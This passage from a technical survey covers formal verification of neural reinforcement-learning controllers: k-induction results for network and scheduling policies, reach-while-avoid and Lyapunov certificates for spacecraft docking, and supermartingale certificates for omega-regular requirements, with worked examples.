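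Amir and colleagues later proved a version of the requirement for slow downloads, but only for cases where the last eight downloads all took the same time. They checked times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, so the proof does not cover viewers whose download times vary. It also shows only that Pensieve does not choose the highest resolution, whereas the earlier requirement was that it eventually choose the lowest.

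DeepRM assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs, and its network has only 20 neurons. The requirements that Amir and colleagues checked for it concern single decisions, so they are safety properties, but the requirement that DeepRM should not wait when it has free resources and jobs to run is close to progress. Within seconds, they proved the stronger property that DeepRM always gives a higher probability to scheduling the second job than to waiting if the queue contains five identical jobs. They covered every level of resource use at once by letting each resource input take any value between 0 and 1.

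DeepRM therefore meets the requirement for a bad reason. It also prefers scheduling the second job to waiting when no resources are free. Eliyahu and colleagues had already seen this fault in individual counterexamples, and the proof shows that the counterexamples were typical of DeepRM's behaviour. Kazak and colleagues mention a further liveness requirement, that no job should wait forever, but did not test it.

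| System | Requirement | Result | k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custard | Does not stay at a constant low rate forever | No violation found (Verily) | 2 | About 1 minute |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, eventually changes its rate | No violation found (whiRL 1.0) | Up to 10 | Seconds |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, eventually raises its rate | Refuted (whiRL 1.0); proof reported (whiRL 2.0) | 2 in both | Seconds in both |
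| Aurora | With heavy losses, eventually lowers its rate | Proved (whiRL 2.0) | 5 | About 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | With fast downloads, eventually leaves the lowest resolution | Refuted (whiRL 1.0) | Each from 2 to 8 | Seconds to about an hour |
| Pensieve | With equally slow downloads, avoids the highest resolution | Proved (whiRL 2.0) | 1 | About 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | With identical jobs waiting, prefers the second job to waiting | Proved (whiRL 2.0) | Single decision | Seconds |

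The networks in these tests differ from the original systems. The solver could not handle the smooth activation functions in Custard and Aurora, so the researchers retrained both with ReLUs and got similar rewards. For whiRL 1.0, they also made Pensieve and DeepRM always take the highest-scoring option, whereas the originals sample from a probability distribution. Eliyahu and colleagues note that this randomness can free a stuck policy, and that some of the systems have hand-written rules that override bad decisions.

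### From network traffic to spacecraft

Proofs of this kind are still uncommon, as the table of tools in the survey by Marzari and colleagues suggests. Two projects from 2024 build on whiRL's methods.

*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) describes one of them, a training program that alternates training with verification and changes the reward according to how far the network is from meeting each requirement. It measures this distance by searching for the strictest version of the requirement that the network already meets. But the example script for liveness assumes that the last of the k states differs from all the earlier ones. Read literally, this excludes the loops that whiRL 1.0 looked for, including the pump stuck at 3, so an engineer would have to search for those separately.

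In the other project, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) applied k-induction to a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. Docking takes far too many steps to chain a copy of the network for each one, so they needed a quantity that keeps falling. The obvious choice, the distance to the target |x| + |y|, does not always fall, because a spacecraft that is drifting away has to brake before it can come closer.

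They therefore proved a weaker statement. From every state in a given range, after some number of steps, either the distance or the speed, |ẋ| + |ẏ|, has fallen by more than a fixed amount ε. If the distance never fell, the speed would have to keep dropping by more than ε until it was negative, which is impossible, so the spacecraft must move closer at some point.

The team split the range into 71 regions and found a proof for each, with k between 1 and 12. Half of the regions took less than two seconds, but the slowest took 72 minutes. Regions near the target were the hardest. Along each axis, the proofs cover positions up to 25 metres from the target and speeds up to 0.2 metres per second. The argument holds only if the spacecraft stays within those limits, which the queries do not check.

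The team had to change the controller before the proof worked. The original network had two layers of 256 neurons, and in many regions the solver found counterexamples at every k the team tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft moved steadily away from the target for many steps before turning around. The team cut each layer to 20 neurons, rewarded the controller for reducing the distance used in the proof, and started training runs within 5 metres of the target instead of 150.

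They also tried dividing the state space into cells and drawing an arrow from one cell to another whenever the spacecraft could move between them. If the arrows formed no loop and none left the grid, the spacecraft would have to reach the target. But they kept finding loops, even after making the cells smaller. A loop of cells does not prove that the spacecraft can follow it, because the spacecraft may enter a cell at a point from which it cannot reach the next cell in the loop.

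Even the successful proof does not show that the spacecraft docks, since it could move closer once and then drift away. Mandal and colleagues would also need to prove that once the spacecraft starts approaching, it always gets closer by at least ε within some number of steps, which they left to future work.

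## Certificates that a policy reaches its goal and stays there

The spacecraft proof did not show that the spacecraft would dock, only that either its distance or its speed would fall. A proof of docking needs a single quantity that keeps falling until the spacecraft arrives. Engineers can rarely write one by hand, but a neural network can learn one. A verifier then has to check only one step of the closed loop, however long the runs are. A function that proves a property of whole runs in this way is called a certificate.

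The simplest case is a deterministic environment with known dynamics, where the state x and the policy π determine the next state, x′ = f(x, π(x)). If the transitions are random, the certificate's value only has to decrease on average.

### A quantity that falls until the goal

A reach-while-avoid certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state. Mandal and colleagues require it to meet three conditions, for some α > β and some ε > 0:

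- V(x) ≤ β for every starting state x;
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x;
- V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.

V must also have a lower bound m. A run starts with V at most β, and V falls by at least ε at every step until the run reaches the goal. V therefore stays below α, so the run enters no unsafe state on the way. After t steps from states outside the goal, V is at most β − tε. Since V cannot drop below m, the run reaches the goal within (β − m)/ε steps.

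For example, suppose the closed loop is x′ = 0.8x, the start is x = 1, the goal is |x| ≤ 0.1, and states with |x| ≥ 2 are unsafe. Let V = |x|, with β = 1 and α = 2. Each step lowers V by 0.2|x|, which is more than 0.02 everywhere outside the goal, so ε = 0.02 works. With m = 0, the bound is 50 steps. Since V stays above 0.1 until the run reaches the goal, the bound can be tightened to (1 − 0.1)/0.02 = 45 steps. The run actually takes 11 steps, because 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.107 and 0.8¹¹ is about 0.086. The bound is loose because ε can't exceed the smallest drop in V, which occurs just outside the goal, while the first step lowers V by ten times as much.

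The fixed amount ε is essential. Under x′ = (x + 0.2)/2, x starting from 1 decreases at every step, but it only approaches 0.2 and never reaches the goal.

The certificate combines two older tools from control theory. A barrier function proves safety. Its value is high on unsafe states, and checking single steps shows that no run can raise it above a threshold. A Lyapunov function, introduced in 1892, proves convergence to a target point. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step.

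### Staying at the goal

None of the three conditions restricts what happens after arrival. Suppose the policy in the example sent the system back to 1 whenever |x| ≤ 0.1. V = |x| would still be a valid certificate, although the system would leave the goal as soon as it got there. The certificate would remain valid even if the policy sent the system to 2, which is unsafe. The conditions therefore guarantee slightly less than the task defined by Mandal and colleagues requires, since that task also forbids unsafe states after arrival. The difference matters for a drone that has to hover, but not for a spacecraft that latches on when it arrives.

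The simplest remedy is to add a fourth condition, that if x is in the goal, so is x′. The goal is then an invariant, and every run eventually enters it and stays there, a property written ◇□ goal in temporal logic. The original example meets this condition because |x| ≤ 0.1 implies |x′| ≤ 0.08.

Another certificate is a Lyapunov function. If one exists, the target is asymptotically stable, which means that runs starting near it stay near it and converge to it. A converging run may never reach the target exactly. For example, under x′ = 0.8x, a run that starts away from 0 gets closer to 0 at every step but never reaches it. But if the goal is a region around the target, a converging run enters the region and eventually stays there for good.

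Checking this by computer weakens the result a little. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, allow a small tolerance because V cannot fall further at the target. In one of their examples, the verifier checks that V(x′) < 0.9 V(x) + 10⁻⁶ for every state in a square. Repeating this step brings V down towards 10⁻⁵, not 0, so the system settles very near the target but perhaps not on it. The run must also stay inside the square, which a falling V alone does not ensure. Engineers therefore usually claim stability only for a set of the form V(x) < c that lies wholly inside the checked region, because a run cannot leave such a set while V keeps falling.

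### Training a certificate and checking it

Mandal and colleagues make both the policy and V neural networks and train them together. For each sampled state x to which the third condition applies, the training penalty is

max(0, ε + δ + V(x′) − V(x))

where δ is a small safety margin. A similar penalty applies to starting states where V is too high. The team gave the first penalty ten times the weight of the second, because a steady fall is much harder to learn. They also trained V alone for a few rounds at the start, since a V with random weights would push the policy in erratic directions.

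Once the penalty is zero on all samples, the verifier Marabou searches for a state between the samples that violates a condition. If it finds one, the team adds several points near that state to the training data, so that the networks learn the right behaviour for the neighbourhood instead of memorising one state, and trains again. The loop ends when Marabou proves that no violation exists or when time runs out. A proof is not guaranteed, because fixing one violation can create another.

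The third condition applies only where V(x) ≤ β, so training can also reduce violations by raising V above β in as many states as possible. To prevent this, the data must include enough starting states, where high values of V are penalized.

The loop adjusts the policy as well as V, so the final proof applies to a new policy, not the one the team started with. To check a finished policy, the team would have to keep it fixed and search for V alone. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, start this search with the value function that training has already produced. If J(x) is the expected discounted cost from x and ℓ(x) is the immediate cost, then J(x) = ℓ(x) + γJ(x′), where x′ is the next state. J therefore falls at a step only if ℓ(x) is greater than (1 − γ)J(x), which discounting does not guarantee.

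Long and colleagues add a second network to J to correct this, and they relax the requirement that V fall at every step. V may rise for a while, as long as a weighted average of its next M values is below its current value, with weights that average at least 1. They report certifying policies trained on two standard collections of simulated control tasks, Gymnasium and the DeepMind Control Suite. When they trained the policy and the certificate together, the relaxed condition also gave larger verified regions than the usual one.

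The choice of verifier affects how far these methods scale. Li and colleagues explain that general-purpose solvers make little use of graphics processors, and that some methods handle only polynomials or fairly shallow networks. Their own verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes a linear lower bound on V(x) − V(x′) over a box of states rather than solving the condition exactly. If the minimum of this bound over the box is positive, V decreases from every state in the box. Otherwise the verifier splits the box and tries again, processing tens of thousands of boxes at once.

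The worked example shows why the bound should be linear. For x between 0.1 and 1, V(x) is at least 0.1 and V(x′) is at most 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 from 0.1 gives −0.7, which is too loose to prove that V decreases, because the two extremes occur at different values of x. A linear bound writes V(x) and V(x′) in terms of the same x, so their difference is 0.2x, whose minimum is 0.02, the ε found by hand.

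### Docking a spacecraft

The docking task has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. A 12-kilogram spacecraft, whose thrusters push with at most 1 newton along each axis, must reach a square 0.7 metres wide around a second spacecraft, the target. Its speed may not exceed 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 metres per second for every metre of distance from the target. It starts at rest in a square around the target and may not go more than a metre outside that starting square.

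Before trying to certify anything, Mandal and colleagues trained policies of several sizes and ran each in 4,000 simulations. The smallest, with two layers of four neurons, kept to the speed limit in every run but docked in only 10% of them. A policy with two layers of 16 neurons always docked but kept to the limit in only 30% of runs. For the proofs, they used two layers of 20 neurons for the policy and two layers of 30 for V.

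Plain certificates almost never worked, so the team made two changes. The first, which they call filtering, was to fix V by hand at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in unsafe states, so that the network had to learn V only for the remaining states. Filtering makes the second condition true by construction and makes the drop in V on entering the goal easier to learn.

The other change was to build the proof in stages. A first policy and certificate cover a small square around the target. A second pair covers a larger square, and its goal is to reach any state that the first certificate covers. A simple switch transfers control from each policy to the next one inwards until the spacecraft docks. Since every stage takes finitely many steps and avoids unsafe states, so does the whole trajectory.

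| Starting square (distance from target along each axis) | Plain certificate | Filtered certificate | Filtered certificates in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 m | 1 of 5 attempts | 5 of 5 | Not needed |
| Up to 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Not needed |
| Up to 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 (2 stages, 2.4 hours) |
| Up to 4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (2 stages, 1.6 hours) |
| Up to 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (2 stages, 1.8 hours) |
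| Up to 11 m | Not tried | Not tried | 5 of 5 (5 stages, 5.7 hours) |

Each attempt was limited to 12 hours. For staged certificates, the success counts refer to the last stage, and the times are the sum of the fastest attempts at each stage. For the largest square, the total is 7.7 hours if the last stage is counted at its average time instead of its fastest. The team used more computing time than these totals show, because it made five attempts at each stage.

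These proofs show that the spacecraft docks. The team's k-induction proof did not show this, but it covered a larger area and a spacecraft already in motion.

The certificate's deadline is too loose to be useful in practice. The team set ε, the minimum drop in V at each step, to 10⁻⁷, so the bound allows ten million steps for every unit by which V can fall. In the simulations, policies of similar size docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. Such a small guaranteed drop also leaves almost no room for error in the model of the spacecraft.

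In their companion study, Mandal and colleagues report several methods that gave no useful guarantee. Forward reachability starts from a set of initial states and computes a set containing every state the spacecraft could reach after k steps, repeating this until the whole set lies inside the goal. The team could not find a sequence of sets that ended inside the goal. Backward reachability starts from the goal and looks for states from which the spacecraft is certain to enter it within k steps, but the team had difficulty finding large enough sets at each stage.

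Besides producing false loops, the grid method failed because every cell on a grid covering 10 metres in each direction had a path that led off the grid. In one such path, the spacecraft moves towards the target for three cells and then enters a cell where it is moving away. These paths may not match any real flight, but the team could not easily rule them out. A certificate avoids this problem because the verifier does not have to chain approximate steps together.

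### Larger systems and longer chains of tasks

Lyapunov certificates for drones have become a standard test for network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark with a neural policy for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, a system usually modelled with six state variables. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that every part of the problem suits the verifiers. Each query covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, where V is the Lyapunov function. A proof covers only the states in that ring, and because it relies on the approximated motion, it does not extend to the real drone.

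*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) extends the idea of joining certificates together to systems whose parts influence one another. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) instead uses one function for a whole sequence of tasks. The function's value at the end of each task must be higher than at the start of the next, so it can keep falling from the first task to the last. A network learns this function from successful and unsuccessful runs on the first n tasks, and the later tasks serve as a test. The experiments use a simulated car and a robot arm. This method measures whether a policy copes with new tasks but does not prove that it will, because the function is learned from examples.

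Two papers describe methods that scale better but give weaker guarantees. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) learns reach-while-avoid certificates from sampled runs and replaces the solver's proof with a statistical bound on how often the certificate will fail on new runs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) checks the certificate while the system is running instead of verifying the whole state space in advance, so the engineer may learn of a fault only when the system is already close to it.

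### When the search finds no certificate

A failed search for a certificate does not show that the policy fails. The network for V may be too small to represent any valid certificate, training may not find one that the network could represent, or the verifier may run out of time.

In principle, a certificate exists for every policy that reaches the goal safely within some fixed number of steps K. Let V(x) be the number of steps left to the goal from x, or K + 1 if x is unsafe or the run from x fails or takes longer than K steps. All three conditions then hold with β = K, α = K + 1 and ε = 1. In the worked example, this V starts at 11, so its bound is exact. But V jumps between whole numbers, and a small network may be unable to reproduce the jumps.

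A certificate of this kind always supplies a deadline, so none exists if no single K works for every starting state. The timer that can count down from any whole number has no such K, yet it always reaches zero. Even a proof that no certificate exists would therefore not show that a system fails.

Long and colleagues give an example where a good policy fails a test that is too strict. The system is x′ = 2x + u, where u is the action, and each step costs x² + u². The best policy depends on the discount factor γ, and it brings x to 0 whenever γ is above 1/3. An earlier method by Postoyan and colleagues (2017) can certify this only when γ is above 0.809. At γ = 0.5, the closed loop is roughly x′ = 0.72x, so x² is a Lyapunov function, but the method's conditions are not met. With the same policies, averaging over two steps lowers the threshold to 0.623, and averaging over more steps brings it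 closer to 1/3.

The same thing happens in safety proofs. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) tried to prove that a neural network driving one car behind another would never crash. They enclosed every reachable state in sets of three different shapes. Rectangles were so coarse that they included a crash. Octagons excluded a crash but kept growing along the road, so they never formed an invariant. A third shape, which bounded the gap between the cars but not their positions on the road, gave a proof for the same network. Bacci and colleagues therefore treat a failed attempt as inconclusive.

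When α,β-CROWN returns "falsified" for a certificate, it has found a state where V does not decrease as required, but the policy may still reach the goal from that state. An engineer can check this by simulating the policy from there. If the run reaches the goal safely, the problem is with V. To show that the policy itself fails, the engineer needs to find a run that enters an unsafe state or repeats a loop outside the goal.

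## Certificates for temporal requirements under chance

The spacecraft's certificate had to fall at every step. No such certificate exists for the delivery robot whose wheels can slip, because a slip leaves the robot where it was. But each move succeeds with probability 0.9, so the number of moves left still falls by an average of 0.9 per step until the robot arrives.

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. If such a quantity W is never negative, and its expected value falls by at least ε > 0 at every step outside the goal, then the system reaches the goal with probability one. On average it takes at most W₀/ε steps, where W₀ is the starting value of W. The robot starts four moves from the dock, so with W₀ = 4 and ε = 0.9 it needs at most 4/0.9, or about 4.4, steps on average.

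This proves only that the robot reaches the dock once. If the robot must return again and again, W must be allowed to rise after each visit, and the certificate must specify when.

### Streett pairs

A Streett pair (A, B) consists of two sets of states. A run satisfies the pair if it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. In other words, if A recurs forever, so must B. Several familiar requirements have this form:

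- The robot returns to the dock again and again: A contains every state, and B is the dock.
- The robot eventually stays at the dock for good: A contains every state except the dock, and B is empty. Since an empty set can't recur, visits to A must stop.
- No order waits forever, if there is at most one at a time: A contains the states with an order waiting, and B contains the states without one.

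Other requirements depend on the order of events, such as "no collision until the robot docks". For these, the pairs refer to the states of an automaton that runs beside the system. The automaton must be deterministic, because a nondeterministic one would add choices to a process that should be purely random. Deterministic Streett automata, which use a finite list of pairs, can express every omega-regular requirement, while deterministic Büchi automata cannot.

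A finite list of Streett pairs is enough because every omega-regular requirement has a deterministic automaton in which the states that recur forever decide whether a run passes. Any such rule is equivalent to a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause is a choice between conditions such as "B₁ recurs" or "A₁ stops recurring". "B₁ or B₂ recurs" means that their union recurs. For "A₁ or A₂ stops recurring", the automaton needs a little more memory, which it uses to make a mark whenever it has seen both A₁ and A₂ since the last mark. The marks stop exactly when A₁ or A₂ stops recurring. Each clause then becomes one Streett pair.

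### The conditions on the certificate

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, introduced the first certificate that covers all these requirements, the Streett supermartingale. For one pair (A, B), it consists of a set of states I and a function W that is never negative on I. They must meet these conditions:

- I is an invariant: it contains every starting state, and the system stays in it with probability one.
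- From a state in A but not in B, the expected next value of W is at most W − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.
- From a state in neither A nor B, the expected next value of W is at most W.
- From a state in B, W may rise. The 2024 version limits the expected rise to some constant M.

Suppose a run has just left B, and W has value w. Until the run returns to B, on average W does not rise and each visit to A lowers it by at least ε. Since W cannot drop below zero, the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is at most w/ε. So with probability one, the run either returns to B or stops visiting A. The formal proof uses a convergence theorem by Robbins and Siegmund about quantities that fall on average except for occasional permitted rises.

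In one of the paper's examples, a process starts at 0 and tosses a coin to decide whether to count through the positive whole numbers or the odd negative ones. The requirement is that the process visits even numbers infinitely often or eventually stays below zero, so A contains the numbers from 0 upwards and B contains the even numbers. Let W be 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones. The process moves from each positive odd number to an even one, so W falls by 1. It moves from each negative odd number to another odd number, so W stays the same, which the third condition allows. W rises only when the process leaves an even number, and the conditions allow that increase.

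The invariant matters if the requirement is only that even numbers recur. A then contains every number, so W would have to keep decreasing along the negative numbers, which is impossible because W is never negative. A process that starts at a positive number never reaches the negative numbers, so the invariant "x is positive" can exclude them from the check.

The conditions do not limit how large W can be at the start. The timer that counts down from any whole number therefore has a certificate here, the number it shows, even though k-induction and the reach-while-avoid certificate both failed on it.

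If a requirement has several pairs, each needs its own W. Abate and colleagues choose the form of these functions in advance, for example polynomials of a known degree, and use a solver to find the coefficients. The solver can find an invariant and a policy at the same time. But the method works only if the expected next value of W has a suitable formula. The policy it produces is also a polynomial or piecewise linear formula, not a trained neural network.

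### Bounds on the probability

The second delivery robot, which breaks down for good with probability 1/91 on each move, has no certificate of this kind, because W would have to keep falling forever after a breakdown, which is impossible. No such certificate should exist, since the robot docks with probability only 0.957, but an engineer may want a proof of that figure.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, allow the system to leave I and add a function V₀ to bound the probability that it does. V₀ is never negative, is at least 1 outside I, and does not rise on average inside I, so the probability of ever leaving I is at most the value of V₀ at the start. If a Streett supermartingale also shows that runs staying in I meet the requirement, the system meets it with probability at least 1 minus that value.

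For the second robot, I contains every state except "broken down". With n moves left, V₀ = 1 − (90/91)ⁿ, which is exactly the probability of a breakdown before docking. The robot starts with n = 4, so the bound is (90/91)⁴ ≈ 0.957, which equals the true probability.

The bound can always be exact if the system has finitely many states. With infinitely many states, some choice of I brings it as close to the true probability as desired. For example, a gambler starts with $10, wins a dollar with probability 0.51 or loses one with probability 0.49, and stops only when ruined. The probability of ruin is about 0.6703. To prove a lower bound on it, we let I contain every amount below some limit y. The proven bound is 0.62 with y = 50, 0.66 with y = 100, and 0.6702 with y = 200. The limit is necessary because the gambler's money, x, grows on average. Inside I, the function y − x falls by 0.02 per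 bet on average, which proves that the gambler is eventually ruined or reaches the limit.

A certificate for the opposite requirement gives an upper bound on the probability that the original requirement holds. Abate and colleagues show that the gambler, starting with $50, has a probability between 0.80 and 0.81 of eventually staying at or above $100 without ever falling below $10.

These results assume that the requirement does not depend on any finite beginning of the run. "The robot eventually docks" violates this assumption, because deleting the first few steps could remove the only visit to the dock. The automaton solves this by recording the visit in its state, so that "has docked" recurs forever after the robot docks.

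Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, reached similar bounds by another route. They use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which still contain some choices, and split the proof into a safety function and a liveness function. Both functions must rely on the same choices in the automaton. The safety function starts at or below some η ≤ 0, and while it is negative it falls by at least ε on average. Its change in one step always lies in an interval of length M. The system then meets the requirement with probability at least

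1 − exp(8ηε/M²)

In the running example, each step adds a random number between −2 and 1 to x, which starts between 2 and 3. If x exceeds 100, it stays there forever. The requirement is that x is at or below zero infinitely often. With x − 100 as the safety function, η is −97, ε is 0.5 and M is 3, so the probability that x gets stuck above 100 is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

This formula requires single steps to have bounded size and the safety function to keep falling on average, whereas V₀ only has to avoid rising. Henzinger and colleagues' automated search also requires polynomial formulas for the system and the policy.

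### When a certificate is sure to exist

All of these certificates are sound, so a valid one proves its claim. But they are not complete, because a system can meet a requirement with probability one and still have no Streett supermartingale. Kura and Unno showed in 2025 that a Streett supermartingale exists exactly when the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is finite from every state in the invariant.

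*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a casino where this number is infinite. A gambler starts with $1 and bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin. A gambler in debt may keep borrowing, but the coin is then biased against them. The casino wants to know whether every gambler eventually falls into debt and stays there, so A contains the states where the gambler is solvent, and B is empty.

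The answer is yes, with probability one. A fair game eventually takes the gambler below zero, and from there the biased coin may prevent any recovery. But the average time before a solvent gambler falls into debt and the expected number of visits to A are both infinite, so no Streett supermartingale can prove the casino's claim.

The solution is to look for a region J outside A such that, from every state in J, the probability of ever returning to A is below some fixed number less than one. The proof must also show that the system reaches B or J with probability one from every state in the invariant. A run that keeps visiting J then has infinitely many chances to leave A for good, so with probability one it eventually does.

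In the casino example, J represents debt. If a gambler in debt wins each bet with probability 0.45, the probability of recovering from a debt of $1 is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Each fall into debt is therefore permanent with probability at least 0.18. To prove that a solvent gambler falls into debt, one can use the gambler's wealth plus one, which stays constant on average and drops by 1 with probability one half on each bet.

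Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues prove that for systems with countably many states, certificates built this way always exist if the requirement holds with probability one. If it holds with lower probability, certificates exist for bounds as close to that probability as desired. The certificates use functions that return ordinary numbers, unlike earlier complete rules, whose functions returned probability distributions and were hard to construct automatically.

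The division into regions also works for continuous states, but the added rules for proving arrival are known to be complete only for countable state spaces. That completeness result does not cover a robot with real-valued position and speed. The proof also needs several functions for each Streett pair, and knowing that these functions exist does not help much in finding them.

### Turning a value function into a certificate

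Reinforcement learning already computes a function on states that tends to rise as the agent gets closer to its reward. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that with the right reward, this value function V gives a Streett supermartingale:

W = C − V

where C is a constant at least as large as any value V can take. The policy stays fixed, and the reward serves only to evaluate it. Each Streett pair has its own reward and therefore its own value function.

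The first reward is 1 in every rewarded state and 0 elsewhere. The rewarded states are those in B and those from which the policy will never visit A or B again. V is then at most C = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. From an unrewarded state s, with next state s′, the Bellman equation is V(s) = γ E[V(s′)], so the expected rise in V is

E[V(s′)] − V(s) = (1 − γ) E[V(s′)]

This is positive if the policy can still reach a rewarded state, so W falls on average. But the certificate needs a fall of at least some fixed ε from every state in A outside B. Abate and colleagues therefore assume that from all these states, the policy reaches a rewarded state within H steps on average, for one fixed H. Since V is at least 1 in a rewarded state, the fall is then at least

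ε = (1 − γ) γ^(H−1)

The timer shows why H must be fixed. The number on the timer is a valid certificate, but C − V is not, because one step changes the discounted value less and less as the starting number grows.

This reward is hard to use in practice because the engineer must identify the states from which the policy leaves A and B forever, which requires already knowing much of what the proof is meant to establish. The problem disappears if the requirement is that the policy keeps returning to some target. A then contains every state, and the reward is 1 on the target. Policies trained with limit-deterministic Büchi automata have requirements of this kind.

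The second reward avoids these sets. It gives a bonus r_B in B, a penalty r_A in A outside B, and nothing elsewhere. It also changes the discounting. Values are multiplied by γ only after a state with a bonus or penalty, and time spent anywhere else costs nothing. Here H bounds the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B, from every state in the invariant, and the bonus must be large enough to outweigh the penalties:

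r_B / r_A ≥ (γ^(−(H+1)) − 1) / (1 − γ)

W is again C − V, now with C = r_B/(1 − γ), and it falls by at least r_A γ^H on average from states in A but not in B. The size of the bonus depends on H, a property of the policy, so the engineer still needs an estimate of H, although Abate and colleagues describe this design as requiring only the specification.

### From 100 to the target in seven steps

In the paper's example, the closed loop is

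x′ = 0.5x + w

where w is random noise between −0.1 and 0.1, and x starts at 100. The requirement is that x never falls below −1 before it settles between −1 and 1 for good. B is empty, and A contains the states in which x has not yet settled or has already fallen below −1.

After six steps, x is about 1.56, and the accumulated noise can change this by at most 0.2. After seven steps it is about 0.78, so x must be below 1 even with the noise. It then stays in the target, because halving a number between −1 and 1 and adding the noise gives a number between −0.6 and 0.6.

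With the first reward and γ = 0.9, the policy collects 1 at every step in the target, so V is 10 and W is 0 there. A state n steps away has V = 10 × 0.9ⁿ. Along a run from 100, the values are:

| Steps left | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 4.78 | 5.31 | 5.90 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10 |
| W | 5.22 | 4.69 | 4.10 | 3.44 | 2.71 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0 |

W falls at every step until x reaches the target, and the first fall is the smallest, at 0.9⁶ or about 0.53. The general formula guarantees a fall of only 0.053, because it assumes that V is at least 1 in a rewarded state, while here V is 10. Dividing the starting value of W by the smallest fall gives an upper bound of 9.8 on the average number of steps, not far above the true value of seven.

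The second reward, with a penalty of 1, produces the same W plus a constant. V is now −5.22 at the start and 0 in the target. Inside the target there is no reward or discount, so the Bellman equation only requires V to equal its expected next value. Any constant satisfies that, so the value 0 must be specified in a program that solves the equation. Abate and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of discounting lacks the usual guarantee behind value-function algorithms, and they leave its practical consequences open.

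### What the theorem does not prove

If a policy meets the requirement with probability one, then by the theorem its value function gives a certificate. Merely having a value function does not show that a policy meets the requirement, since every policy has one. The delivery robot that always waits never collects a reward, so V is 0 everywhere and W is 10 everywhere. The conditions fail because W never falls.

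Only that check proves anything about a particular policy. If it succeeds, the guarantee holds even if H is unknown and W came from a rough estimate or a guess. As with other certificates, a failed check is usually inconclusive, because the policy, like the timer, may have no fixed H, or W may contain errors. The engineer also needs an invariant, and Abate and colleagues do not provide a way to find one.

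For a finite system with an exactly computed W, a failed check is conclusive if the invariant contains only reachable states. If a policy in such a system meets a requirement with probability one, the average times involved are finite, so some fixed H exists.

### Eight requirements on a grid

Abate and colleagues tested both rewards on a 20-by-20 grid with walls. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6, and the agent stays in place if a wall blocks the way. The agent can also choose to stay put. Some cells are holes (h), and others belong to zones named a to e.

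For each of eight requirements, the team took one policy that meets it with probability one and another that does not. They computed the value functions exactly by solving a system of linear equations, then checked the certificate's conditions at every reachable state. As an independent test, they computed the probability that each policy meets its requirement with PRISM, an established program for checking finite probabilistic models.

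| Requirement | Automaton states | Streett pairs | Probability for the failing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach b | 2 | 1 | 0.176 |
| Reach b and never enter h | 3 | 1 | 0.453 |
| Eventually stay in e and never enter h | 3 | 2 | 0.105 |
| Visit b infinitely often | 2 | 1 | 0.217 |
| Visit a and b infinitely often and never enter h | 6 | 1 | 0.833 |
| If a or b recurs, eventually stop visiting e | 7 | 2 | 0.021 |
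| Visit c, then d, then a and b infinitely often, and never enter h | 6 | 1 | 0.077 |
| If a recurs, so does b or c | 3 | 1 | 0.074 |

All the policies that meet their requirements produced valid certificates, and PRISM calculated that each of these policies meets its requirement with probability 1. None of the failing policies produced a valid certificate. The check does not distinguish a policy that succeeds 83% of the time from one that succeeds 2% of the time, because these certificates can only prove that a requirement is met with probability 1.

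The experiment confirms the theorem on a problem that existing tools already solve. Even with seven automaton states, the grid has at most 2,800 combinations of cell and automaton state, and PRISM also computes the probability. The method would be more valuable for systems with infinitely many states, where PRISM's approach does not work. A neural network would usually have to approximate the value function for such systems, and the team left those experiments to future work.

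### Why a good approximation can still fail

Suppose a network's estimate of V is wrong by at most d. It may be too high by d in the current state and too low by d in every possible next state, so the estimated change over one step can be wrong by 2d. Where W must fall by ε, the proof still holds if 2d is less than ε. In the example that starts at 100, an error of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 10 would be acceptable.

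Where the only requirement is that W not rise on average, there may be no margin for error. In the example's target, W stays at exactly 0. Once x has settled between −0.2 and 0.2, the noise keeps moving it over the same values, and W must be constant across them. If W fell on average from some of these values and never rose on average from any, it would keep falling in the long run, which is impossible because x keeps returning to the same values. A network whose output varies between 0.001 and 0.002 there fails the check, although its error is tiny.

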